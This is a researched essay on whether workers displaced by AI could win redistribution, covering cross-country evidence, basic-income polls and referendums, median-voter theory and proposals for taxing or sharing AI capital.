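Displaced workers have fared much better in some countries than in others. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) used the same method to compare seven European countries. Earnings losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden and about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Countries that did more to help unemployed people find work or retrain tended to have smaller losses, but the countries differ in many other ways, so those policies may not be the reason. The study also covers ordinary mass layoffs, so it can't show whether the policies would help as much if a whole occupation disappeared.

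Denmark lets employers dismiss workers fairly easily but pays low earners who lose their jobs up to 90% of their former wage for up to two years. In the 2010s it spent around 2% of GDP on training, job-search help and similar measures, compared with about 0.1% in the United States. In Sweden, unions and employers have run job security councils since the 1970s. Employers fund the councils with a small percentage of their wage bill, and advisers can start helping workers as soon as they receive notice. In 2022 Sweden added a grant that lets experienced workers study for up to about a year on as much as 80% of their pay, subject to a cap. Workers can receive it without losing their job or proving that automation displaced them.

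German workers also fared better than Americans when factories adopted robots. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that robots did not raise German factory workers' risk of losing their jobs. Many moved to different tasks at the same employer. Factories instead created fewer jobs for young people starting work. Strong unions can protect people who already have jobs, but if AI mainly reduces junior hiring, the people who need help most may not have joined a union yet.

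Germany's coal closures are probably the best example of generous terms. In 2007 the federal government, two states, the mining company and the miners' union agreed to end subsidized hard coal mining by 2018 without compulsory layoffs. Younger miners received training or moved to other work, and older ones received payments until retirement. The last mine closed on schedule. In 2020 parliament passed a law to end coal power by 2038, with up to €40 billion for the affected regions. Coal workers aged 58 and over can receive adjustment payments for up to five years until their pensions begin.

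Much of this depended on institutions that long predated the closures. Since 1951, workers' representatives had held half the seats on the supervisory boards of large coal and steel companies, so owners could not easily close a mine without negotiating. Pension agencies could handle the payments. Few miners were left by then, after decades of decline slowed by government subsidies. Because the government had decided on the closures, everyone knew the cause and the date, so nobody had to investigate each job loss.

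Within Germany, timing made a large difference. Lusatia, a coal region in the former East Germany, lost about nine in ten of its lignite mining jobs in the decade after reunification, when the whole eastern economy was collapsing. The 2020 law covers its remaining miners, but the far-right Alternative for Germany is now the strongest party in much of the region. Generous terms for the last few thousand workers could not undo the earlier losses, and voters there also have other grievances.

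American coal regions had no comparable agreement. Autor and colleagues found that employment there was still depressed more than 25 years after the industry's decline began in 1980.

### How AI displacement could differ

Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects* reports that the China trade shock left 6.3% of the US population with a net loss of real income, even after accounting for cheaper goods. Most other Americans gained a little, and few of them had a personal reason to demand compensation for those who lost. AI could affect a much larger share of workers, in every state.

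AI may also affect people with more political influence. Many of the jobs most exposed to language models are office jobs in large cities, often held by college graduates. More than three-quarters of US citizens with a bachelor's degree voted in 2020, compared with fewer than six in ten of those with only a high school diploma. Graduates are also more likely to know journalists, officials and donors. If Thewissen and Rueda are right that risk changes the views of higher earners the most, the threat of AI could lead some higher earners who oppose redistribution to support it.

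Education also helped places recover from Chinese competition. The areas around Hickory and Raleigh in North Carolina were among the most exposed in the country. In Hickory, 43% of working-age adults had a factory job in 2000 and about 16% had a college degree. In Raleigh, 17% worked in factories and 34% had a degree. Autor and colleagues found that the damage to overall employment fell mainly on areas with few graduates, like Hickory. Raleigh had an advantage because employers in growing industries wanted educated workers, but AI could weaken that demand.

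But displaced graduates might not unite. A factory closure hurts almost everyone in a small town, while AI may eliminate one accountant's job and raise the pay of another in the same office. The second accountant would have to pay more tax to support the first, and has as much influence over how the city votes.

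## What surveys and votes show about support for basic income

Poll results on basic income depend heavily on the question. In a survey that Gallup ran with Northeastern University, 48% of Americans supported a UBI as a way to help people who lose their jobs to AI, and 52% opposed it. Support was 65% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans, according to SciPol's *Americans split on universal basic income for workers displaced by AI*. When Gallup repeated the survey in the US, Britain and Canada, a slight majority of Americans again opposed a UBI, but about three-quarters of people in Britain and Canada supported it (quoted in Hot Air's *Universal Basic Income has majority support in the UK and Canada*, 2019).

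In a 2019 NPR/Marist poll, only 26% supported giving American adults $1,000 a month. Washington Examiner's *Just 26% of American voters support a universal basic income* notes that Gallup's question had mentioned AI and had not named an amount. Those differences can't fully explain the low support, because a year later the Pew Research Center found much more support for the same monthly amount. Gilberstadt's (2020) *More Americans oppose than favor the government providing a universal basic income* reports that 45% were in favor and 54% against, even though the question specified that people would receive the money "whether or not they work." By then most households had received a pandemic check, which may have made the idea seem less strange.

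Europeans are generally more favorable. In YouGov's *Nearly half of Britons support introducing a universal basic income* (2024), 46% were in favor and 33% against. Guy Standing, a co-founder of BIEN, cites higher figures in *A revolution by stealth?*, including support well above 60% in six European countries and 85% in Catalonia for a payment of €600 a month. Catalonia's planned trial lost most of its funding six months after that poll.

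### When respondents hear about the cost

Support drops when pollsters mention how a basic income would be funded. In a 2017 survey by Ipsos MORI for the University of Bath, 49% of British adults aged 75 or under supported a basic income that would cover basic needs. Support fell to 37% if it meant cutting existing benefits, 30% if it meant higher taxes, and 22% if it meant both.

In 2016, the European Social Survey asked people whether they would support a monthly payment to everyone that would replace many other benefits and be funded by taxes. Support ranged from about a third in Norway and Switzerland to 80% in Lithuania, and was generally higher in countries with more poverty. Roosma and van Oorschot (2020) analyzed the answers and found that people who wanted benefits to go only to the poor were more likely to support basic income. Many supporters therefore seem to want more help for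 poor people, and could lose interest if opponents point out that millionaires would get the same payment.

The share of people in Britain who think the government could afford a basic income fell from 35% in 2022 to 23% in 2024, and supporters' lead over opponents shrank from 20 points to 13. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects American support to fall similarly once a campaign begins, because people like a transfer when they picture themselves receiving it, until opponents persuade them that they would be paying for it.

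### Switzerland, Hamburg and Oregon

Switzerland voted on a basic income proposal in 2016. During the campaign, supporters laid out an enormous poster in Geneva with the question "What would you do if your income were taken care of?" Some marched dressed as robots to argue that machines would soon do much of the work. The proposal did not specify how large the payment would be or how it would be funded, which let opponents define the cost. The government estimated it at 208 billion francs a year, about a third of the economy's output, and said that 25 billion of this would have to come from new taxes or spending cuts. Opponents also warned that people would stop working and that the payment would attract immigrants.

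About 77% of voters rejected basic income in Switzerland's 2016 referendum, on a turnout of about 47%. Swiss voters reject roughly nine in ten popular initiatives, but seldom by this much. Polls in the weeks before the vote had found support of about a quarter. Polls on basic income can evidently be accurate when respondents know a specific proposal and have heard the case against it.

In October 2025, Hamburg voters rejected even a trial of basic income. It would have paid 2,000 residents up to €1,346 a month for three years, so the payments would have cost at most about €97 million in a city of 1.9 million people. According to Statistikamt Nord's *Volksentscheide und Referenden in Hamburg seit 1998*, 62.7% voted no and 37.3% yes, on a turnout of 43.7%. To pass, the proposal needed a majority of the votes and yes votes from at least a fifth of the electorate, and it met neither condition.

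Hamburg's city government and every party except the Left opposed the proposed basic income trial, according to osna.fm's *Hamburg Votes for Climate Action, Rejects Basic Income*. A common objection, which the economist Wohlschlegel (2025) discusses in *Voters in Hamburg have rejected universal basic income*, was that recipients would work less and make labor more expensive. Voters could also reasonably have thought another trial unnecessary, since a Berlin nonprofit had published the results of a three-year German experiment that spring.

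Low turnout may have hurt the proposal, because young people are the most supportive of basic income and the least likely to vote. But the same electorate approved a stricter climate law that day with 53.2% of the vote, despite opposition from the government and business groups. At least 91,000 people who voted for the climate law did not vote for the trial, so neither a conservative turnout nor the parties' advice can fully explain the defeat.

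Oregon held the closest American equivalent in November 2024. Measure 118 would have placed a 3% tax on large companies' sales in the state and divided the money equally among residents, an estimated $1,600 a year each. Voters would not have paid the tax themselves, but opponents, including the Democratic governor, argued that companies would pass it on in higher prices and that the measure would damage the state budget. About 78% voted no, in a presidential election in which three-quarters of registered voters took part. The result suggests that funding a dividend with a tax on AI companies may not make it easy to pass.

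Swiss voters recently approved a larger state pension but rejected a tax increase to help pay for it. In March 2024, more than 58% voted for an extra month's pension each year, as Cyprus Mail (2024) reported. In November 2026, 55.2% rejected an increase in value-added tax from 8.1% to 8.5% that would have covered about a third of the cost, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise* (2026). Pensioners will still get the extra payment, and parliament has to find another way to fund it.

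Some of those voters may have wanted the rich to pay instead of shoppers. But a year earlier, 78.3% of voters had rejected a 50% inheritance tax on the super-rich after wealthy entrepreneurs threatened to leave the country (Bloomberg's *Swiss Reject Millionaire Inheritance Tax Fearing Exodus of Rich* (2025)), a threat AI companies could also make.

### Whom people want to help

The extra pension had an advantage that basic income lacks, because most people think pensioners have earned their money. Researchers call this deservingness. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot identified five things people consider when deciding who should get help: how much someone needs it, whether they are to blame for their situation, whether they seem grateful, whether they belong to the same group, and whether they have contributed or will.

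Support for benefits depends especially strongly on whether people blame the recipient for his situation and think he is willing to work. Aarøe and Petersen (2014) asked about 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Danes about a man on welfare. Given no further information, Danes supported benefits more than Americans did. Other respondents read either that he had always worked, had been injured on the job and was keen to return, or that he was healthy, had never had a regular job and was not motivated to find one. Each description almost eliminated the difference between the two countries, with Americans and Danes about equally generous to the injured man and about equally strict with the unmotivated one.

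An accountant who loses a job to software after 20 years resembles the injured man. A graduate who has never found a job has no record of contributions, and if jobs become scarce, it will be harder for anyone to prove that they want one. A UBI also pays people whom voters consider undeserving, and because it has no conditions, voters can't tell who is trying to find work.

People may not support cash for laid-off workers just because the workers were not at fault. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) showed Americans fictional news reports about layoffs at a garment plant, varied only the cause, and asked whether the government should do nothing, give the workers financial help or limit imports. Only bad management increased support for financial help. New technology did not, even though the workers were equally blameless. People may see technological change as nobody's fault, or as something workers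 should adapt to. If so, support for cash could depend as much on whether voters blame AI companies as on their sympathy for the unemployed.

### Warning people about AI

Several experiments have tested whether information about AI changes what people want from government. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. It randomly assigned respondents to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote AI. The third statement combined the two.

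In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, a category that included a universal income, minimum wages and unemployment benefits, and they did so by similar amounts. Drawing attention to AI seems to have increased support for redistribution as much as predicting job losses did.

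The survey also offered respondents a choice of real petitions on Change.org. Nearly 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign, and the pessimistic statement did not mobilize them either. Three percent would still be millions of signatures in a country the size of the United States, though signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than paying a tax.

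Opinion shifted even less in a study by Menon and Zhang, who told 2,440 Americans in March 2024 that experts expected AI to replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their support for retraining or a UBI. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable.

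Attempts to persuade people through AI also had little effect on their views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers spent two months trying to influence participants through an AI system the participants were using, and asked them every week whether the government should provide "every American with a Universal Basic Income."

When information about automation does change opinions, it sometimes increases support for limits on AI rather than for cash payments. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a language model perform a central task of their occupation. Watching it changed their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for traditional redistribution. Battiston and colleagues also cite work by Borwein and others, who found that automation does less than offshoring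 to make voters favor candidates who promise to protect workers.

There are exceptions. Golin and Rauh (2022), cited in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), found that information about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 British adults and had some of them use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, but they were more supportive of progressive social policy, perhaps because they were thinking of other people's jobs.

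Most of these experiments took place before AI had visibly affected hiring, and reading a one-paragraph warning is a weak substitute for losing a job. The experiments are better evidence of how warnings affect opinion than of what people would want during mass job loss.

### What Americans voted on in November 2026

By the 2026 midterm elections, Americans had become pessimistic about AI's effect on work. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that more than 7,300 adults surveyed in October expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots.

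Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but no candidate clearly won on a promise of income support. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates who talked about AI and won may have done so because it was a good year for their party.

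Voters were much clearer about data centers. They voted against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opposition had been widespread for months. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them. Opponents outnumbered supporters even among Republicans.

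A data center is easy to oppose because residents can see it, blame it for their electricity bills and stop it with a local vote. Income support needs an act of Congress, and none of these local measures proposed it. The results therefore show that anger about AI can win votes, but not whether that anger would lead voters to support redistribution.

### Taxes on AI companies and the value of work

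The public's views on who should pay look easier to change than its views on work. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 people could choose as many policies as they liked, and 39.9% picked a tax on AI companies and data centers that would fund a dividend for all Americans. Free retraining drew 37.3%, a difference within the margin of error, and only 17.7% wanted to ban AI. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found 59% support for a UBI if a tax on AI companies paid for it. But 70% supported using the tax for better unemployment insurance, and 74% for job training or new jobs.

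A larger survey, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), found a similar pattern. It measured support for 79 policies after respondents had read short arguments on both sides, and supporters outnumbered opponents for 61 of them. Training and other labor market policies did best, and proposals that held AI companies responsible also did well. CSAIP, which campaigns for sharing the gains from AI, concedes that it would be hard to win support for some policies large enough to address the problem. Respondents also read only one-sentence objections, a much milder test than the months of advertising that Oregon's voters saw.

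Workers at risk from automation may want different policies than the wider public does. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that they tend to support compensation but not necessarily investment in skills. A 50-year-old may see little point in training for another job that software could take. But as long as these workers are a minority, everyone else's preferences will probably decide which policies pass.

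Most Americans want AI's profits to be shared, but they would rather the government guarantee jobs than pay a universal basic income, according to a Blue Rose Research poll of 12,000 people described in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Even among young people and nonvoters, fewer than 30% welcomed the idea of pursuing their own interests while AI did most of the work.

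*What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026), a survey supported by Google DeepMind, tested how attached people are to their jobs among 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of it. That share hardly varied with income. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the money, while the rest cared more about purpose, the company of others or status.

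These answers suggest that many people would accept full pay for not working, but the polls suggest that they hesitate to offer it to others. This reluctance is consistent with the research on deservingness, and it makes a basic income harder to pass than its appeal to recipients would imply. It also favors proposals that tie payments to a recognized contribution, such as caring for relatives or volunteering, which many of the workers in Jacobs's survey said they would do if they no longer had a job.

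Attachment to work could weaken as AI spreads. Workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would leave it for a somewhat smaller income than other workers would, although Jacobs can't tell whether the threat of automation caused this or pessimistic people ask for less anyway. Resistance to taxes has shown less sign of weakening. Swiss voters refused to pay 0.4 percentage points more in value-added tax for a pension increase they had already approved, and a basic income would require a far larger tax increase.

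## Theory: when a displaced population can win redistribution

Most people earn less than the average income, because a few very high incomes pull the average up. A flat tax that the government paid out in equal shares would therefore leave most voters with more money. Yet voters in Switzerland and Oregon rejected universal payments by more than three to one. Economists have studied this puzzle for decades, and their explanations help show whether mass job loss would change the result.

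### The median voter

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) makes the optimistic case for redistribution. In its model, everyone pays the same share of their earnings in tax and receives an equal payment, and the country votes on the tax rate. Poorer voters prefer higher rates. Under majority rule, the rate preferred by the voter with the median income wins, because it would beat any other rate in a head-to-head vote. Voters stop short of taxing away all earnings because they know that high taxes discourage work.

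Lind (2005), in *Why is there so little redistribution?*, presents a simplified version. Suppose that a tax at rate *t* pays each person only *t* − *t*²/2 of the average income, because the rest is lost when people work less or avoid the tax. If the average income is *m*, a voter with income *y* ends up with

(1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2)*m*.

A small increase in the tax rate costs this voter an amount proportional to *y* and brings in an amount proportional to (1 − *t*)*m*. The voter prefers the rate at which the two are equal, *t* = 1 − *y*/*m*. Anyone with at least the average income prefers no tax.

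If the average income is $100,000, a median voter with $70,000, roughly the ratio among American households, prefers a 30% tax. This voter pays $21,000, receives $25,500 and gains $4,500. A median voter with only $20,000 prefers an 80% tax, pays $16,000, receives $48,000 and gains $32,000, even though almost a third of the country's income is lost at that rate. If AI reduced the median voter's income from 70% to 20% of the average, the model predicts that the tax would rise from 30% to 80%.

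### How many people would have to lose their jobs

Early displacement might barely affect the median voter. If 10 out of 100 voters lose all their income, spread evenly across income levels, the median voter has those 10 people and 40 employed people below them. The median voter therefore still has a job, at about the 44th percentile of the 90 who still work, and earns slightly less than the previous median voter.

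The table extends this calculation. It assumes that incomes follow a lognormal curve, a lopsided shape economists often use, and that the median starts at 70% of the average. The lost wages either disappear from the economy or become profits for a few people at the top.

| Voters who lose all income | Median voter's percentile among those still employed | Preferred tax if lost wages disappear | Preferred tax if they become profits |
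|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50th | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 44th | 31% | 38% |
| 30% | 29th | 38% | 57% |
| 40% | 17th | 48% | 69% |
| More than 50% | No longer employed | 100% | 100% |

If displaced workers' wages disappear, average income falls along with the median voter's, so that voter has less to gain from redistribution. If the wages become profits instead, there is more to redistribute. Once most voters have no income, they want the tax rate that raises the most money. That rate is 100% in this simple formula but lower in Meltzer and Richard's full model, where nobody would work if the state took everything.

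The effect also depends on who loses their job. If all 10 people had earned less than the median voter, the median voter's income would not change, but if all 10 had earned more, the new median voter would be the person previously at the 40th percentile. Layoffs among well-paid office workers would therefore shift the vote more than layoffs among cashiers, provided those laid off vote.

### Why the prediction has usually failed

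*Inequality and Redistribution* (Bénabou 2022) lists three predictions of the median voter model: that income largely determines who wants redistribution, that more unequal countries redistribute more, and that governments redistribute more as inequality grows. Bénabou judges all three "largely false." Many poor people vote for the right, Scandinavian countries redistribute more than the United States, which is more unequal, and growing inequality has often helped politicians who cut taxes for the rich.

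Lind's review of the statistical evidence is nearly as negative, although some of the tests it covers were flawed. Researchers often measured inequality after taxes, which is low in countries that redistribute a lot. Lind simulated 1,000 societies with random tax rates and showed that this method makes inequality and redistribution look negatively related even when they are unrelated. Studies that used pre-tax income gave mixed results. More unequal Norwegian municipalities relied more on property taxes, as the model predicts, but more unequal US states redistributed less.

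Giving poor people the vote has had a smaller effect than the model implies. VoxEU's *Can democracy help inequality* reports that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16% in the long run, for example from 20% of GDP to about 23%. But the same research found no robust effect on inequality. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, found some evidence that inequality tends to rise after democratization where the middle class is not much richer than the poor.

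One explanation is that richer people vote and donate more, so the voter who effectively decides may be richer than the median. Another is that people expect to move up. In a simulation based on US data, Bénabou found that 65% of people earned less than the average while 77% could expect to earn more than the average later. But voters who fear falling more than they hope to rise would still want some protection, and AI could make that fear more common. A junior accountant who no longer expects to become a partner has less reason to oppose higher taxes on partners.

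Beliefs about effort may be harder to change. Bénabou argues that where the safety net is weak, people have a strong motive to believe that hard work pays, because the belief keeps them motivated. So they vote against redistribution, which keeps the safety net weak. Greater inequality can even strengthen the belief. Religion and race also divide people who would gain from the same tax, and AI would not remove those divisions.

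### Promises made under pressure

People without much influence over elections have sometimes won redistribution by threatening revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) concluded in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with money alone, so they gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, by the same two economists, explains that poor people can usually threaten a revolution only briefly, often during a crisis, and that the elite has no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed.

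Suppose a revolution would be worth 5 a year to the poor, and the elite offers them 10 a year to prevent it. The elite can't commit to paying once the threat of revolt has passed, which economists call a commitment problem. If the poor can threaten revolt in only one year out of five, they can count on the money only in those years, so the offer is worth an average of 2 a year and they reject it. The right to vote might bring them only 6 a year, but it would do so every year, because they would help choose the government. If they could threaten revolt in four years out of five, the original offer would be worth 8 a year, and the elite could keep its power.

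The timing of some reforms fits this account. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. But the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* cites research showing that states could not collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote, so elites could hardly have offered redistribution instead of the vote. Elites may have avoided building strong tax systems that a later government could use against them. A government that promises to share AI profits also needs a way to tax them.

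Rich democracies have already extended the vote, so Acemoglu and Robinson's theory applies to them only by analogy. But they still have a milder commitment problem. The US Congress, for example, let the monthly child payments lapse once they no longer seemed necessary for the pandemic.

### When employers no longer need workers

Several writers on AI fear that ordinary people could lose all power to make threats. Lermen (2025), in *Universal Basic Income in an AGI Future*, argues that work gives people leverage because even the worst rulers have depended on their subjects' labor. A strike does not hurt an employer who can replace the strikers with software. Lermen adds that if machines also replaced the police and the military, people would have no realistic way to rebel or protest. Governments have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and automated forces might not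 refuse.

In 2025 Kulveit and others called a similar process gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts this process with older accounts in which AI systems seize control suddenly. It also points out that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed many people, those people would keep some leverage.

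David Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 paper, told Wiblin in an interview that democracy spread because of competition between countries, not moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. This fits the evidence that governments taxed the rich most heavily when they needed mass armies. If AI can do the work and the fighting, governments will have less reason to invest in their citizens.

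Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its people. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that this link between taxes and representation is crucial and puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel, vote or stop working.

Oil states offer a rough test because their governments depend on income that requires few workers. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats ruled both. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's ruler may have been more generous because he faced a serious rebellion in the early 1970s and wanted to prevent another. Norway, which was a democracy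 with strong unions before it found oil, has shared its oil wealth widely. A state can therefore treat citizens well without needing their labor, and rebellion or strong institutions may lead it to do so.

*A small sketch of a vital problem*, a short forum post, warns that a fall in the demand for labor won't necessarily lead to a UBI, and that any UBI could be meager. Like BIEN, it urges people to secure guarantees before they lose their bargaining power. However, when 10% of workers have lost their jobs, the other 90% can still strike, but most of them have little immediate reason to want higher taxes. Once more than half have lost their jobs, they can outvote everyone else but can no longer put pressure on employers by striking. Early guarantees therefore depend on employed people fighting for protection that most of them don't need yet, as Swedish unions have done through the job security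 councils.

In *Beyond Redistribution*, Liu wants workers to use their leverage to influence the technology itself, through unions, employee ownership and industry-wide bargaining. Liu argues that a tax-funded UBI leaves companies in control of what they automate. It might also encourage them to automate more aggressively, because the state would support the people they laid off. Bargaining over automation could slow job losses, at least for people who already have jobs.

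Even a guarantee that workers win early has a commitment problem, because legislators can repeal it once employers no longer need workers. Alaska cut its dividend and Mexico ended Prospera even though both programs had many recipients.

### Votes, growth and the owners' self-interest

People who lose their jobs keep the right to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The best evidence for this argument comes from people who already live without wages. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people, whose labor has little market value. Pensioners, for example, have no employer to strike against, but they often get what they want through elections.

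Displaced workers would not have all the pensioners' advantages, because most voters expect to grow old but far fewer may expect to lose their jobs for good. But governments still depend on soldiers, police and civil servants, who might refuse to serve a leader who ignored an election. Votes should therefore remain powerful as long as people staff the state, even if AI has replaced many office workers.

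Wealthy owners could still gain more influence legally, for example by paying for campaigns and media. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials once citizens' labor loses its value. It disputes only the claim that these leaders would lose power too, even if AI systems pursued the goals their makers intended. But leaders keeping their power would do little to protect displaced workers, who would depend on those leaders' decisions.

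Economic growth could make redistribution much cheaper relative to output. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of US output. The same payment would take about 5% of output if output doubled, and about 2% if it grew fivefold. Fivefold growth would take about 17 years at 10% a year, but more than 80 years at 2%. However, if the payment stayed fixed, recipients would fall far behind everyone else. A payment that rose in line with output per adult would always cost about a tenth of output.

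The money for redistribution may also arrive later than people need it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models three groups of workers. In the model, AI lowers the wages of people whose tasks it can do, such as translators. The wages of people such as nurses rise in line with the economy, and those of the engineers who build AI rise faster. The tax on engineers needed to keep the first group's consumption at its old level rises at first and later falls.

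For example, suppose the translators have lost 10 in total and the engineers earn 100, so a 10% tax on the engineers covers the loss. Later the loss is 30 and the engineers earn 150, so the tax has to be 20%. Later still the loss is 40 but the engineers earn 800, so 5% is enough. If the aim is instead for all workers to gain equally, the tax has to keep rising as AI improves.

Jackson and Kanik also found that if one company controls AI, its early profits are too small to compensate the workers who lose out, so the government has to tax highly paid workers as well. In their model, the workers who lose out find lower-paid jobs. The government might have to pay far more if they found no work. Growth is therefore a good reason to think that a rich country could eventually afford a basic floor, but it helps much less in the years when displacement begins.

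Owners might also choose to pay. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium," in which robot owners cooperate only with other owners who make a yearly transfer to the rest of the population, so each pays to avoid being shut out. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this, because a shock or a new agreement among the owners could end it. Lermen is skeptical of such generosity, and notes that Elon Musk promised a "universal high income" but helped cut American aid for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis.

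Owners have little reason to support people's incomes just to keep them as customers, although some people expect them to. If an owner gives people $100 and they spend it on the owner's products, the owner has given away the products. Each owner would also prefer that the others pay. A wish for stability is a better motive, but it would be weaker if automated security made owners less afraid of unrest.

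### What to tax when wages shrink

Meltzer and Richard left capital out of their model, so voters in it can tax only earnings. If AI did all the work, those voters would have nothing to redistribute. Real governments can also tax profits and property, but they depend heavily on taxes on wages.

Suppose a country produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers as wages, and its only tax takes 30% of wages. The government collects 18. Then AI doubles output to 200 but reduces wages to 40. The same tax now collects only 12, so revenue has fallen from 18% of output to 6%. To get back to 18% of output, the government would have to take 15% of the other 160, which goes to owners. That rate is not especially high, but the tax would be hard to collect from companies that can move.

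How far wages would shrink depends on whether AI can do every essential task. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare both possibilities in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. If some essential tasks still require people, human work becomes the bottleneck and eventually commands high wages, so labor keeps a substantial share of income. If AI can do them all, labor's share falls toward zero and most income goes to the owners of computers and robots. The economists expect this hardware to be scarcer than software, which is easy to copy.

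Their argument implies that a tax on the use of AI models, such as a "token tax" on the text that models process, could reduce inequality at first, when AI companies earn large profits from their software. But if competition and copying make software cheap, the tax will bring in a shrinking share of national income. Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on capital, including computers and robots, to work better in the long run. However, owners can move capital abroad or hide profits in tax havens, so governments would probably need to cooperate.

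Land can't move to a tax haven, and governments can easily measure electricity use. But natural resources account for less than 5% of income, so taxes on them may raise too little. Growiec and colleagues cite Korinek and Lockwood's finding that consumption taxes could play a primary role during the transition because a constant rate does not discourage investment. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so these taxes fall harder on them unless the government returns enough of the money. Consumption taxes would also miss much of the economy if AI used a large share of output to build more machines.

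Redistribution is even harder in countries without leading AI companies because the winners may live under another government, a case the median voter calculations don't cover. If a foreign system replaces workers at a call center in Manila, much of the profit may go to owners in the United States. Filipino voters could elect a government that wanted to redistribute the profit, but it would have trouble taxing income earned abroad.

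### Giving people income or capital

Because governments can break promises of income, some economists would rather give people a share of the capital that produces it. Trammell and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, compare the main proposals by how much control they give recipients. With a UBI, citizens control capital only indirectly, by voting for politicians who can tax and regulate companies in their country.

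A public wealth fund gives citizens somewhat more control. The state can vote and collect dividends even if a company it holds shares in moves abroad. But citizens still depend on the state to pass the money on, and Alaska's legislature has kept much of its fund's earnings for other purposes.

Under universal basic capital, the government gives each person assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. Dividends go directly to shareholders, so legislators do not have to approve the payment every year. Shareholders may also be able to vote on how the companies behave. But a public fund that used its votes aggressively could have more influence over companies than millions of scattered shareholders, or than people whose shares carried no votes.

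Trammell and Ho also consider an extreme version, in which citizens could physically switch off some of the machines they owned, restoring something like the power to strike. They acknowledge that this could be extremely dangerous for critical infrastructure, and use the example mainly to show how far control could go.

People who received a UBI could buy shares themselves, so the state needs a reason to invest for them, and Trammell and Ho offer several. Many people might save too little because they are used to living on wages and trust the state to keep paying. Wide ownership could also protect everyone from a few owners with overwhelming power, a benefit that individual buyers would not fully consider. And a large fund may be able to invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

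Income from capital would also adjust to an uncertain future. Growiec and colleagues warn that a UBI fixed in money terms would become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. A government could link it to capital income, but owners would have an incentive to lobby against the link. Dividends from shares would grow with AI profits without such a link. If those profits turned out to be small, the shares would pay little, but fewer people would probably have lost their jobs.

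But people can sell shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated in a few hands. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their basic capital. Such a rule would protect recipients from poverty and pressure to sell, but it would leave them with less control over their capital. They would still depend on a government to enforce the rule, and a later government could tax the dividends heavily.

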